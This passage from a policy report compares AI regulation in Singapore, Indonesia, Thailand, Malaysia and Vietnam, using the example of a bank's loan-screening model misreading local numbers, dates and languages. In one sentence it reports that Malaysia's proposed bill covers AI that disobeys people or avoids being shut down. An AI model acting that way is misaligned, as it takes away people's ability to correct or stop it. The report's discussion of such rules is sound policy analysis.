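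The third step would reveal the most. Suppose the model misreads 3% of Tamil applications and 0.5% of English ones, and the bank tested it on 50 applications in each language. The chance of finding no errors in the Tamil sample would be 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. The bank could then honestly report no errors in Tamil, even though the model was six times as likely to misread a Tamil application as an English one. With 500 applications in each language, the bank would expect about 15 errors in Tamil and two or three in English, a difference that would be hard to miss.

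A good inspector would therefore ask about the size of the sample as well as the result. General guidance that tests should be representative does not specify a sample size, so the effect of a voluntary text depends heavily on whether MAS's staff know enough statistics to object to a sample of 50.

Explaining each recommendation would be harder, because the reasons a language model gives may not be the real ones. The bank could reduce the problem by using the language model only to extract facts, such as income and existing debts, and passing them to a simpler scoring model. Staff could then check the extracted facts against the application and see how each one affected the score.

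Approval in Singapore should not determine whether the bank's other branches can use the model. In its 2024 review, MAS warned against treating AI approved for one country as approved for others, because the data and conditions may differ. The 2026 guidelines also have a group-wide element, so if the bank had its head office in Singapore, MAS could probably ask how it controlled the model in Bangkok and Hanoi. Thai borrowers could then benefit somewhat from Singapore's supervision, though MAS would have no general authority over other lenders in Thailand.

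An applicant refused by a bank in Singapore could complain to the bank, but she would not normally receive the inspector's findings. If MAS made the bank correct the model, future applicants would benefit, but she might never learn that the bank had refused her by mistake. Vietnam's law at least lets someone harmed by a high-risk system claim compensation.

### Can existing law replace an AI act?

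Han-Wei Liu, a legal scholar at Singapore Management University, calls Singapore's combination of guidance and existing law the "adjacent-law model". In an abstract reproduced in *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (Solum, 2026), Liu argues that passing an AI act is not a reliable measure of a state's ability to govern AI. A government with dense general and sector laws and technically capable regulators may be able to control the risks through those laws and adapt more easily as the technology changes.

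Banking supports this argument. Vietnam's law imposes more definite duties on the loan-screening system, but Vietnam was still building its portal and assessment system in 2026. MAS already had inspectors, access to banks' records and experience of imposing costly measures. If both regulators received the same complaint, MAS would probably find the fault sooner. But flexibility has also meant delay. MAS began consulting on its guidelines in November 2025, and the last of them will take effect almost three years later.

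The argument is weaker for companies without a regulator like MAS. Suppose a retailer used the same Californian model to screen job applicants. Data protection law would apply, and a workplace fairness law that parliament passed in 2025 will prohibit several kinds of discrimination once it is in force. But nobody would routinely inspect the model or expect the retailer to keep an inventory of its AI systems. The authorities would depend on complaints from rejected applicants. The retailer could use Moonshot or join the Sandbox, but companies that most need testing may be less likely than others to volunteer.

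A second gap concerns foreign developers. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies governing general-purpose AI in their sample had mandates older than the technology, and that duties to report incidents followed channels borrowed from other regimes. Such duties apply to the developer only if the older regime already covered it. MAS can require the bank to test the Californian model, negotiate a better contract or stop using it, but it cannot use its powers over banks to make the developer evaluate the model before release or tell other customers about a fault.

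Pressure from banks may sometimes be enough. If five large banks refused to buy a model without test results in Tamil and Malay, the developer would have a good reason to produce them. A single small bank would have much less influence, and a developer could share the results only with banks. MAS noted in 2024 that many financial firms might depend on the same few models, so one fault could affect them all. MAS could compare the test results of the banks it supervises and notice a shared fault early, but a retailer using the same model to hire staff might never hear of it.

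Liu's claim is therefore more convincing for banking than for the economy as a whole. It also depends on conditions that few other ASEAN members meet. A government with a weak financial regulator could quickly copy every Singaporean framework, but it would need years to train the inspectors who make banks take them seriously.

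## Guidance, sector rules and unfinished AI laws in Indonesia and Thailand

Neither Indonesia nor Thailand had a general AI law in early December 2026. Thailand had a detailed draft, while Indonesia had two unsigned presidential regulations and a proposal to write a bill. For now, a bank in either country that uses a Californian model to screen loan applications is regulated mainly by banking supervisors and data protection law.

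### Indonesia's circular and the unsigned regulations

In December 2023 Indonesia's communications minister issued a circular on AI ethics to companies that program AI and to operators of electronic systems. It lists nine values, including inclusiveness, security, transparency, accountability and the protection of personal data. The minister also asked operators not to let AI determine decisions that concern humanity. That could cover every loan to a poor family or only matters of life and death. A circular is not legislation in Indonesia, so the ministry cannot punish a company just for ignoring one.

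Indonesia's government has been preparing two presidential regulations, one on a national AI roadmap and one on AI ethics. Both were awaiting President Prabowo Subianto's signature in September 2026, according to *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026). As of early December, there was no known report that he had signed either.

The roadmap mostly concerns the state's own use of AI. Widianto (2026), in *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs*, reports that it sets out how ministries and regional governments should adopt AI from 2026 to 2029 to promote economic growth. The president's priority programmes, such as a $15 billion free-meal scheme, come first. The communications ministry also described the planned rules as a way to promote productive use, according to Antara News' *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology* (2026). Ministries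 could follow the roadmap without anyone testing the models that banks use to assess credit.

The ethics regulation might matter more to the bank, but it is unclear what it would require of companies. Indonesian law does not allow a presidential regulation to create criminal penalties. A strict regime for AI would therefore need a statute or have to rely on penalties in existing laws.

Indonesia's parliament has only begun to discuss an AI law. On 17 November 2026, its communications commission asked for an AI bill to be added to the 2027 legislative programme (Putra 2026, *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*). Bob Hasan, who chairs the body that draws up the programme, replied that this would depend on an academic paper, the study that normally accompanies an Indonesian bill. Without one, the bill would probably go on the medium-term list.

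### What already binds companies in Indonesia

Indonesia's 2022 Personal Data Protection Law covers most organisations that handle personal data, and its two-year transition ended in October 2024. Organisations must ensure that personal data are accurate, and must assess the risks before using the data in ways that could seriously affect people, such as automated decisions. People can object to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal consequences or affects them significantly. The maximum administrative fine is 2% of annual revenue, which would be 200 billion rupiah (about $12 million) for a bank with revenue of 10 trillion rupiah.

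Enforcement of Indonesia's data protection law is weak. The law requires the president to set up a data protection authority, but he had not done so by late 2025, a year after the transition period ended. It is unclear whether the authority has begun work since. The communications ministry has handled data protection in the meantime. The law also leaves the procedure for fines to a further government regulation.

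The ministry has more direct power over online services. Under a 2020 regulation, private operators, including those based abroad, must register before serving Indonesian users. They must also remove prohibited content within 24 hours of a request, or within four hours in urgent cases. The ministry can block services that do not comply. In July 2022 it temporarily blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the games platform Steam for failing to register, and in January 2026 it blocked the chatbot Grok.

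Blocking is one of the few ways to put pressure on foreign companies with no staff or assets in Indonesia. But it is crude, because blocking the Californian company over one bad product could also cut off hospitals and schools that used its other products without trouble. The ministry learns from registration who runs a service, but not whether the service reads Indonesian correctly.

For banks, the most useful rules come from the Financial Services Authority (OJK), which licenses and inspects them. In its 2025 guidance on AI, OJK asks banks to manage risks throughout a system's life, with clear responsibility and human oversight. The guidance has no penalties of its own, but OJK also has binding rules on banks' information technology, which cover risk management and contracts with suppliers. These rules generally require banks to keep their systems in Indonesian data centres unless OJK permits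 otherwise.

The bank in the example may therefore need OJK's permission to send loan files to a model in California. Before granting permission, OJK could ask for the model's error rate on 500 Indonesian applications, an opportunity that Indonesia's AI texts do not provide.

| Text in Indonesia | Status in December 2026 | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Law, 2022 | Binding | A planned authority, with the communications ministry acting meanwhile | Fines of up to 2% of annual revenue, orders to stop processing |
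| Registration of online services, 2020 | Binding | Communications ministry | Blocking |
| Rules on banks' information technology | Binding | OJK | Warnings, a lower supervisory rating, limits on new products |
| Circular on AI ethics, 2023 | Advice | Communications ministry | None |
| AI guidance for banks, 2025 | Advice | OJK | None of its own, but OJK can consider it in supervision |
| Presidential regulations on the roadmap and ethics | Drafts, with no known signature | The president and ministries | None yet |
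| AI bill | Proposal for the legislative programme | Parliament | None |

Officials have also made appeals that fit none of these rows. In late October, Nezar Patria, Indonesia's deputy communications minister, called for robust measures against AI risks, according to Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026). A bank's lawyers could treat his speech as a hint about future rules, but it isn't binding.

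### A misread salary in Jakarta

A loan applicant at the bank's Jakarta branch writes that she earns Rp8.500.000 a month, or about $500. Indonesians use full stops to separate thousands, but the model reads the figure as a decimal and records an income of 8.5 rupiah. It recommends refusing the loan, and a hurried loan officer agrees.

Her right to object to automated decisions may not help, because an officer formally made this one. If she found out about the missing zeros, she would have a better case under the duty to keep personal data accurate, and could ask the bank to correct its record. If the bank refused, she could complain to the ministry, or to the new authority if it was operating. She could also take the dispute to OJK or the financial industry's dispute resolution body.

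OJK is better placed to find the fault because it can inspect the bank without waiting for a complaint. An examiner could compare the recorded incomes in 300 files with the original applications. If the model had misread 15 of them, or 5%, OJK could use its information technology rules to make the bank fix or suspend the system. OJK's AI guidance does not require banks to report an error rate for each language, so whether it would look for such errors depends on its examiners and their priorities.

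### Four years of Thai drafts

Thailand began drafting AI rules earlier than Indonesia. Its Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), a public body under the digital ministry, has led the work. In 2022 the agency drafted a decree on businesses that use AI, and in 2023 it drafted an act on promoting AI innovation. Critics found both too broad and burdensome, according to the legal directory Global Law Experts, and ETDA started again.

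In May 2025 ETDA consulted on principles for a single AI law. Under these principles, each industry's regulators would have decided which systems were high-risk or prohibited, according to MLex's *Thailand opens public consultation on revised AI regulatory framework* (2025). Providers of high-risk AI would have had to follow a recognised method of risk management. Failing to meet a standard would not automatically have broken the law, but a provider could have been liable if the failure caused harm, according to *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* from AustCham Thailand, the Australian chamber of commerce in Bangkok.

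ETDA had planned to send a draft to the cabinet by the end of July 2025. Instead, it released a new draft act a year later and took comments until 14 August 2026. The new draft is firmer in several ways. The government would name high-risk systems by royal decree, and people harmed by AI could claim compensation without proving negligence.

According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand’s Proposed AI Law* (2026), ETDA will revise the bill after consulting other agencies, the ministry will take it to the cabinet, and it will then go through the ordinary legislative process. The law firm expected enactment and entry into force to take six to 24 months, which would bring the law into force between early 2027 and mid-2028.

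There is no sign that the cabinet has approved the bill. On 20 October the cabinet reviewed 39 bills that it had already approved, and bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026) does not name the AI bill among them. The article names only some of the 32 bills in parliament, but an AI bill is very unlikely to have got that far nine weeks after its consultation closed. ETDA was still promoting the draft on 18 November, according to the news site PostToday's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026).

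### What the 2026 Thai draft would require

The draft would apply to AI that affects people in Thailand, wherever the company is. The fullest English account is Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), which describes three groups of systems:

- Prohibited AI manipulates people through subliminal techniques, or causes unfair discrimination on a broad scale by processing irrelevant data. A national committee could add further kinds.
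- High-risk AI is what a royal decree designates as affecting national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities.
- Designated AI needs notification, registration or a licence before use, under a later decree.

Baker McKenzie (2026) counts deepfakes, chatbots and generative AI as a fourth group, for which companies would have to be open about the use of AI.

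The draft would require providers of high-risk AI to make it fit for its purpose, fair and subject to meaningful human control. Deployers would have to manage risks, follow the provider's instructions, assign capable people to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months and report unforeseen risks. Rajah & Tann Asia criticise the draft for giving little guidance on which measures would be adequate or how to assess compliance. For example, a bank could not tell from the draft whether testing 50 applications was enough.

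Foreign providers would need a local coordinator or an authorised representative. For some types of system, the representative would need full authority to act for the provider, with no limit on liability. A Thai regulator could then serve orders within Thailand instead of sending them abroad. Some small foreign companies might stay out of Thailand because of the cost, but a leading developer could easily afford it.

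A regulator could order companies to correct inadequate measures. It would need the minister's approval and a court order to suspend or recall a system, and could later ask the court to have internet providers block it. This process is slower than in Vietnam, where the authorities can suspend some systems themselves, but it better protects companies from hasty or political decisions. Fines would range from 1 million to 5 million baht (about $30,000 to $150,000).

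It is unclear who the regulator would be. Rajah & Tann Asia found no clear single regulator and expected industry regulators to write many of the detailed rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency closes consultation on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a role for an existing committee. Both could be right if the committee planned policy while industry regulators continued to supervise their own sectors, as the Bank of Thailand does with lenders.

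If parliament passed the act in its present form, the rules on launching AI products would apply immediately, and those on risk control, supervision and serious incidents would apply 180 days after publication. Many duties would also not apply until the decrees were issued. Thailand could therefore have an AI act for months before any system was legally classified as high-risk.

### Thai guidance and the laws in force

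Until then, ETDA's AI governance centre writes guidelines, monitors risks, trains staff and advises organisations. According to PostToday, its guidance covers setting up a governance structure, planning how to use AI and handle its risks, and controlling each system from the first data to its retirement. ETDA also provides self-assessment tools and plans a sandbox for supervised trials. Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at the agency, said in a 2025 article on Magzter that Thailand's AI rules had so far consisted of soft law and that the country needed a statute.

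Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act of 2019 has been fully in force since June 2022. Unlike Indonesia's law, it has a working authority, which fined an online retailer 7 million baht in 2024 after a leak of customer data. The maximum administrative fine is 5 million baht per breach, and courts can award victims up to twice their losses on top of compensation. The act requires accurate data but gives people no general right to contest automated decisions. In July 2026, the government consulted on amending the act to bring it closer to international standards, according to the news site Prachatai (2026).

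The Bank of Thailand, the central bank, consulted on AI risk guidelines for financial firms in June 2025 and issued them later that year. The guidelines make boards and senior managers responsible for AI, and cover data, testing, security and human supervision. They call for more care where customers have more to lose. Like Singapore's guidelines, they depend on the regulator's other powers for enforcement. Banking law lets the central bank order a bank to correct poor risk management, and the central bank also has binding rules on information technology.

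| Text in Thailand | Status in December 2026 | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Act, 2019 | Binding, with amendments under discussion | Personal Data Protection Committee | Fines of up to 5 million baht, compensation, prosecution for some offences |
| Banking law and rules on information technology | Binding | Bank of Thailand | Correction orders, fines, limits on business |
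| AI risk guidelines for financial firms, 2025 | Supervisory guidance | Bank of Thailand | None of their own, but inspectors can consider them |
| AI governance guidelines and self-assessment tools | Advice | ETDA | None |
| AI act | Draft | Still to be settled | Proposed fines of 1 to 5 million baht, suspension, recall and blocking |

### A misread date in Bangkok

An applicant at the Bangkok branch writes that he has worked for the same employer since 2560. The Thai calendar runs 543 years ahead of the Western one, so he means 2017. The model treats 2560 as an impossible date, reports that he has no verifiable employment and recommends refusing his application.

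A test in English would not reveal this mistake. Kashyap makes the same point about the region's banks and hospitals, where a good result on English data is no evidence that a model can read Thai medical notes or Indonesian loan files. PostToday lists bias in loan approval as a known risk, and audit trails and synthetic data as common responses. An audit trail would help here because an officer could trace the refusal to the date. Synthetic data protect privacy, but if an engineer in California invented the applications, they might all have Western dates.

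Under current law, the applicant could ask the bank to correct its record and complain to the data protection authority if it refused. Thai credit law also entitles people to a reason when a lender rejects them because of credit bureau data, but that would not help him, because the error came from misreading his own form. As in Jakarta, a banking inspector is the official most likely to notice that the model makes the same mistake every week.

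The draft act would change the loan applicant's position more than the bank's. Lending is not among the fields that Tilleke & Gibbins list for high-risk AI, so the bank might not have to keep logs or manage risks unless a decree widened one of the categories. The ban on discrimination probably would not apply either, because employment history is relevant to a loan. But the draft makes those responsible jointly liable for damage regardless of fault, with few defences, and as the law firm describes it, this liability is not limited to high-risk systems. The applicant could seek compensation from the bank or possibly the developer, though, as in Vietnam, he would have to prove his loss.

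In this respect, the draft does more to compensate for the harm than to detect it. The government could easily change that by adding credit decisions to the high-risk fields, as Vietnam has done.

### Why the general laws are late

Much of the delay in Thailand came from rewriting. ETDA started again after criticism of its first drafts, then turned a set of principles into a full bill. Politics probably slowed the work further, since Thailand changed its prime minister in September 2025 and held an election in February 2026, and a new cabinet may have different priorities.

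Indonesia's delay is harder to explain. Communications minister Meutya Hafid called specific AI rules urgent in June 2026, according to Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026). CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026) reported that the government was still preparing both presidential regulations in July. By September they needed only a signature, and no public explanation is known for the delay since then. The obstacle in parliament is clearer, as Putra reports that the commission asking for an AI bill is still busy with bills on cybersecurity and broadcasting.

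### Whether to wait

Supporters of waiting may still want AI to be regulated. Pachara Naripthaphan, whose proposals PostToday reported in September 2026, thinks Thailand should have a framework with different standards for different risks, but sees no need to rush into a strict law. He would use existing laws first and update them. Countries that wait can also learn from earlier laws elsewhere. The EU postponed some deadlines because the technical standards were not ready, and Vietnam's law took effect before companies knew which systems were high-risk.

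Kashyap accepts a delay in passing AI laws, provided that banks and hospitals must meanwhile obtain the supplier's test results, run their own tests on local data, and keep records. Their contracts should require suppliers to give advance notice of changes to the model, report incidents promptly and cooperate with inspectors, and should let the bank or hospital suspend use. If a supplier refuses, the bank or hospital should test more, use the model for less, or do without it. OJK and the Bank of Thailand could ask for nearly all of this under their existing powers, without waiting for parliament.

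Others think existing instruments are too weak. The *Jakarta Post* editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) calls it "fundamentally insufficient" to rely only on executive orders and administrative decrees for such a consequential technology. In Thailand, participants in a human rights assembly discussed advancing the AI bill so that someone would have to assess risks and take responsibility for them, according to the news site The Active (2026).

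The argument for using existing laws first depends on those laws being enforced, so it is stronger in Thailand than in Indonesia. Thailand's data protection authority has already fined companies. Indonesia's maximum fine is higher, but companies are unlikely to face it without a functioning authority and a procedure for imposing fines. Completing Indonesia's data protection regime would probably protect more people in the next year than starting an AI bill, and it needs no new statute.

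Waiting for AI laws also does more harm outside banking, where, as in Singapore, no regulator routinely inspects most companies' AI. Meanwhile, the Indonesian government plans to use AI across its own programmes, so a family wrongly denied free meals could be among the first to need a right of appeal.

### Drafts that commentators treat as law

Some commentary makes these regimes look more finished than they are. In November 2025, when Thailand had only draft principles, Chaiyaporn offered businesses a compliance guide in *Thailand's New AI Laws* (2025) and expected enforcement from 2026. Chaiyaporn also promised a breakdown of the "new AI governance laws" and their requirements in another article that month, *Thailand's AI Regulatory Sandbox and the Path to 2026 Governance* (2025). A company that followed such advice closely would have prepared for a text that ETDA has since rewritten.

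Kosada Law's *Reading Thailand's Draft AI Law* (2026) is more careful, but it calls the statement that Thailand has no AI law "only partially accurate" because of draft principles, which are not legally binding. A better reason to qualify the statement is that data protection and banking law already apply to AI.

Dave Laksono, a deputy chair of the parliamentary commission, made a similar mistake when he asked for an Indonesian bill. According to Putra, he said that neighbours such as Malaysia and Singapore already had detailed legal frameworks for AI. Singapore has no AI act, and Kashyap reports that Malaysia's minister told parliament in October that his government would table its bill early in 2027. Indonesia is behind Vietnam, but not as far behind Malaysia and Singapore as Laksono suggested.

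A bank can check whether a law described in a compliance guide has been enacted by looking for its official reference. Thailand publishes its acts in the Royal Gazette, and Indonesia gives each presidential regulation a number and year on promulgation. If the guide cannot supply that reference, the bank should treat the duties it lists as a prediction of what the law may require.

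## How far the ASEAN guides shaped national rules

ASEAN encouraged governments to consult its 2024 guide when writing their own AI policies. The binding texts that followed show little sign that governments did so. Vietnam borrowed mainly from the EU, Thailand began drafting before the guide existed, and Singapore had already written the framework on which ASEAN based its own. The guides may have had more effect on voluntary national texts. Malaysia's AI bill, due in parliament in early 2027, will be a further test of the guides' influence.

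### Telling influence from resemblance

Borrowed wording, dates, and citations in laws, drafts and explanatory papers can help show whether a guide influenced a national text. It also helps to ask what the government would probably have written without the guide.

Shared principles are weak evidence that a country's drafters used the ASEAN guide, because many other organisations recommend the same ones. Suppose transparency would appear in 95% of national AI texts whose drafters used the guide and in 90% of those whose drafters did not. Finding it in a Thai draft would then raise the odds that its drafters used the guide by about 6%. An unusual sentence that matches the guide word for word is much stronger evidence. If such a sentence would appear in 10% of texts whose drafters used the guide and in 0.01% of others, finding it would raise the odds a thousandfold.

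Some of the resemblance is also older than the guide. *Governance of artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia* compared the AI policies of Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam with those of Australia and Singapore, both by reading the texts and by topic modelling, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur together. It found the policies largely compatible, despite some key differences. The first four countries had all published national AI strategies by 2022, so they probably agreed on much before ASEAN wrote its guide.

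Comparisons like this can show that two texts are similar and which came first, but not why the drafters chose their words. A researcher would need interviews or meeting minutes to find that out. The comparisons also contain no evidence about what companies did.

### How Singapore's framework became ASEAN's

The clearest case of influence ran from a member state to ASEAN. The headings of ASEAN's 2024 guide show how closely it follows the Singaporean framework that Linklaters compared with it. When Singapore's data protection regulator, PDPC, updated its 2019 edition as the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), it renamed two of the four main parts. For example, "Customer Relationship Management" became "Stakeholder interaction and communication". ASEAN's guide has the same four headings in the same order, including both new names, so its drafters almost certainly worked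 from the 2020 edition.

Singapore's framework asked companies to consider the severity and probability of harm, and the 2020 edition added whether the harm could be reversed. ASEAN's advice on human involvement includes all three factors.

The guide's structure came from Singapore, but a reader who relied only on the sources acknowledged in its introduction would credit UNESCO and the EU. There, ASEAN names UNESCO's recommendation and the EU's ethics guidelines as texts that the drafters consulted, but mentions Singapore's framework only as an example of what governments had published.

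Singapore was also well placed to promote its model. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, chaired the 2024 meeting of ASEAN's digital ministers, according to BowerGroupAsia's *ASEAN Announces Much-Anticipated Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. The other governments still had to agree, but a finished framework that created no legal duties was easy to accept.

A government whose text resembles the ASEAN guide may have copied Singapore directly, which makes ASEAN's influence elsewhere harder to trace. Brunei is a plausible case of that influence. In mid-2024, a few months after ASEAN published its guide, Brunei's regulator consulted on a voluntary guide with nearly the same title. Malaysia's voluntary guidelines of September 2024 are a weaker case. They have seven principles, as ASEAN's guide does, but Malaysia had already listed its seven in a national roadmap for 2021 to 2025.

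### Liu's comparison of four countries

The most direct study of this question is Han-Wei Liu's 2026 comparison of Vietnam's law, Thailand's draft, Malaysia's proposal and Singapore's mix of guidance and existing law. According to the abstract reproduced by Solum, Liu found that the ASEAN guides set a voluntary minimum that largely matches the principles of the OECD, UNESCO, the UN General Assembly and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. The four countries agree on these principles but differ sharply on scope, risk classes, institutions, liability and regulatory sandboxes.

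The differences between national rules matter to companies. Vietnam gives its science ministry the main role, while Malaysia proposes a new central authority and Singapore relies on existing regulators. Vietnam's no-fault liability covers only high-risk systems, while Thailand's would apparently extend beyond them. In Vietnam, sandbox results can count towards a conformity assessment or reduce a company's duties. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox arranges tests but offers no such legal relief.

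Liu concludes that each government adapted shared ideas to its own legal traditions, institutions and development plans. Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia use AI legislation to build up their industries as well as to control risks. ASEAN also recommends training workers and supporting start-ups, but most governments with an AI strategy would do that anyway.

Liu sees this variety as evidence that the "ASEAN Way" is working largely as designed, with members building different systems on a common minimum. Smerchuar is less satisfied, concluding in *Emerging Ethical AI Governance in Southeast Asia through Global and Regional Frameworks* that the guide's voluntary status limits how far it can ensure consistent implementation. Consistent implementation is the more demanding test. If the aim was only to let each country choose, almost any set of national laws would count as success, including laws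 that would have been identical without the guides.

### The Brussels effect and Vietnam's law

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. In its *de jure* form, other governments pass laws like the EU's. In its *de facto* form, companies apply EU rules worldwide because a single product is cheaper than several. Liu's comparison of legal texts is evidence only about the *de jure* form. Liu rejects strong versions of that form for ASEAN because none of the four countries reproduced the EU's framework.

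Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, written by lawyers who advise companies in Vietnam, instead describes many of the Vietnamese law's concepts as "lifted" from the EU's AI Act. The two views are compatible, because Vietnam adopted the EU's concepts of high-risk systems, conformity assessment and the marking of AI-generated content, and combined them with parts of its own, such as the Prime Minister's list and a state fund for AI development.

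MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam’s AI Law signal a new model of AI governance* argues that Vietnam borrowed the EU's structure and vocabulary without its institutions. The best evidence for this is that 17 of the law's 35 articles leave details to the government. The article is less convincing when it contrasts Vietnam's self-classification with outside conformity assessment in the EU. Vietnam also requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, in some cases by an outside body, and the EU lets providers of many high-risk systems assess themselves.

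The drafting history also suggests EU influence. An earlier draft of Vietnam's law had four risk levels, with banned uses at the top, according to Digital Watch's *Vietnam unveils draft AI law inspired by EU model*. The final law has three levels and puts the bans in a separate article, so it looks less like the EU's, but the basic approach is the same.

Neither Rajah & Tann Asia nor MediaLaws names the ASEAN guides as a source of Vietnam's law. That is only weak evidence against their influence, since commercial lawyers naturally compare a new law with one their clients already know, and the drafters' own papers might acknowledge the guides. But Vietnam had other reasons to follow the EU. MediaLaws mentions the country's free trade agreement with the EU and its competition with neighbours for technology investment, so Vietnam would probably have passed much the same law without the ASEAN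 guides.

The same is probably true of Thailand, which drafted its first AI decree in 2022. Its current draft bans AI that manipulates people through subliminal techniques, a distinctive phrase that is also in the EU's list of prohibited practices.

### Malaysia's bill as a further test

Malaysia should be among the countries most likely to use ASEAN's guides, because it championed the regional safety network and will host its secretariat. If Malaysia's drafters made little use of the guides, the guides are unlikely to have strongly influenced less committed governments.

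Malaysia's National AI Office published a consultation paper on the AI Governance Bill on 10 July 2026 and took comments for three weeks. Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) describe the proposal as a move from voluntary guidelines to legally enforceable accountability. The government first planned to introduce the bill in 2026. By September it was aiming for the first quarter of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026).

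The paper proposes three risk tiers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026). Unacceptable systems are those developed or deployed with intent to cause harm. High-risk systems create a risk of harm without that intent, and low-risk systems pose no foreseeable material harm. A ban that depends on intent is unusual. The EU also bans some manipulative AI because of its effects, even if the company did not intend harm.

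Malaysia would count at least four kinds of harm: death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a fundamental liberty, and breach of any written law. If the bank in the example used its loan-screening model at a branch in Kuala Lumpur, a wrongly refused loan would not count as death, injury or, normally, loss of liberty. The model might therefore be low-risk unless its mistakes also broke a law, such as the duty to keep personal data accurate. Rahmat Lim & Partners call the list non-exhaustive, so the final bill could settle the matter by adding financial loss.

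Malaysia's proposal shares some features with ASEAN's guide, but those features also appear elsewhere. It has only two roles, developer and deployer, whereas Vietnam adds a provider. Colorado's 2024 AI law uses the same two roles. The proposal also assesses the likelihood, severity and reversibility of harm, which are standard factors in risk management. Its definition of a developer differs from ASEAN's. Malaysia includes anyone who materially shapes what a system can do, which would cover a company that only adapts another firm's model. ASEAN defines a developer as an entity that "designs, codes, or produces" a system. At least one other publication uses ASEAN's definition, but it is a law firms' handbook rather than a statute, Drew Network Asia's *ASEAN guide to how the use of artificial intelligence is regulated*.

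The Malaysian government's public statements do not point to one model for the AI bill. In February, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia would give special attention to citizens' rights and moral questions and might differ from Western practice, according to The Sun Daily's *AI Governance Bill to prioritise ethics, accountability* (2026). The public notice inviting consultants to help draft the bill, MyDIGITAL's *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill*, calls for international comparisons but does not mention the ASEAN guides or the EU's act.

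In other respects Malaysia is going further than ASEAN. In late October, digital minister Gobind Singh Deo defended the bill's coverage of AI that disobeys people or avoids being shut down, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*. ASEAN's 2025 guide had left such dangers for future consideration. On 24 November Gobind told parliament that the bill would introduce incident reporting, and that the government was setting up an AI safety institute to test systems and develop standards. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) reports that he also spoke of mandatory responses to risks such as children's emotional dependence on chatbots.

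Once the bill is public, its definitions and explanatory statement will be better evidence of the guides' influence than the consultation paper. A definition copied from ASEAN, or an official acknowledgement of the guides, would be the first good evidence that they had shaped a binding AI law.

### Where the main features probably came from

| Country | Feature | Likely source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
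| Singapore | Four components, severity and probability of harm | Its own earlier framework | Strong, since it came before ASEAN's guide |
| Vietnam | High-risk systems, conformity assessment | EU AI Act | Strong, from the concepts and the earlier draft |
| Vietnam | AI development fund | Domestic industrial policy | Fairly strong |
| Thailand | Ban on subliminal manipulation | EU AI Act | Fairly strong, from the wording |
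| Thailand | Liability regardless of fault | Perhaps its 2008 law on unsafe products | Moderate, since that law uses the same principle |
| Malaysia | Liberties defined by the Federal Constitution | Domestic law | Strong |
| Malaysia | Two roles, likelihood and reversibility of harm | ASEAN, Singapore or general practice | Weak, since all three fit |

### What interoperability would require

Even if the guides did not produce similar laws, ASEAN could still make different laws interoperable, so that a company could use the same tests, documents or certificates under more than one of them. Liu considers this the region's next task. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) argues that interoperability does not require a single regulatory model, because the effect of rules matters more than their form.

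Regulators would first need a table showing which terms correspond. The bank, which built its screening system on a Californian model, is a provider and deployer in Vietnam but would be a developer and deployer under Malaysia's proposal for the same work. Regulators would also need to compare risk tiers, since the system could be high-risk in Vietnam and low-risk in Malaysia.

Member states would also need common test methods and an agreement to accept one another's results. ASEAN has done this for other products. Under an arrangement signed in 2002, members accept test reports on electrical equipment from approved laboratories in other member states. A similar arrangement for AI could list approved testing firms and specify how many applications they must check and what counts as an error.

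Language limits how far ASEAN countries can rely on each other's AI tests. A model that reads English payslips well may misread Vietnamese ones, whereas a toaster that is safe in Singapore is probably safe in Vietnam. Vietnam could sensibly accept a Singaporean testing firm's method and competence, but should still ask for results from tests in Vietnamese. Regulators would also have to watch for companies taking every system to the most lenient tester in the region.

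Politics could also be an obstacle. Liu distinguishes trust in how a system behaves from trust in where it comes from. If one government judged models by their test results and another excluded models from China or the United States, a shared test could not reconcile their approaches.

### What the bank still has to do country by country

For now, the bank has to meet each country's requirements separately. A conformity assessment in Vietnam will not by itself satisfy the banking supervisors in Singapore and Thailand, or replace any permission the bank needs to process Indonesian loan files abroad. If Malaysia's bill passes as proposed and the bank opens a branch there, the bank will also have to apply the bill's five principles and report AI incidents in Malaysia.

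The bank's branches can still share much of the work. A single contract could require the Californian supplier to provide documents for every regulator, and one team could design the language tests for every branch.

Incident reports would be harder to combine. Suppose staff find that the model has misread 60 applications, and correct the errors before the bank refuses anyone. Malaysia's proposal covers near misses, so the bank would have to report this one. In Vietnam it would first have to decide whether the error had risked significant harm. Singapore has no general duty to report AI incidents. The bank could record the cause, the number of applicants and the correction once, but its lawyers would still have to decide for each country whether to send the report.

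## Whether companies follow voluntary AI rules

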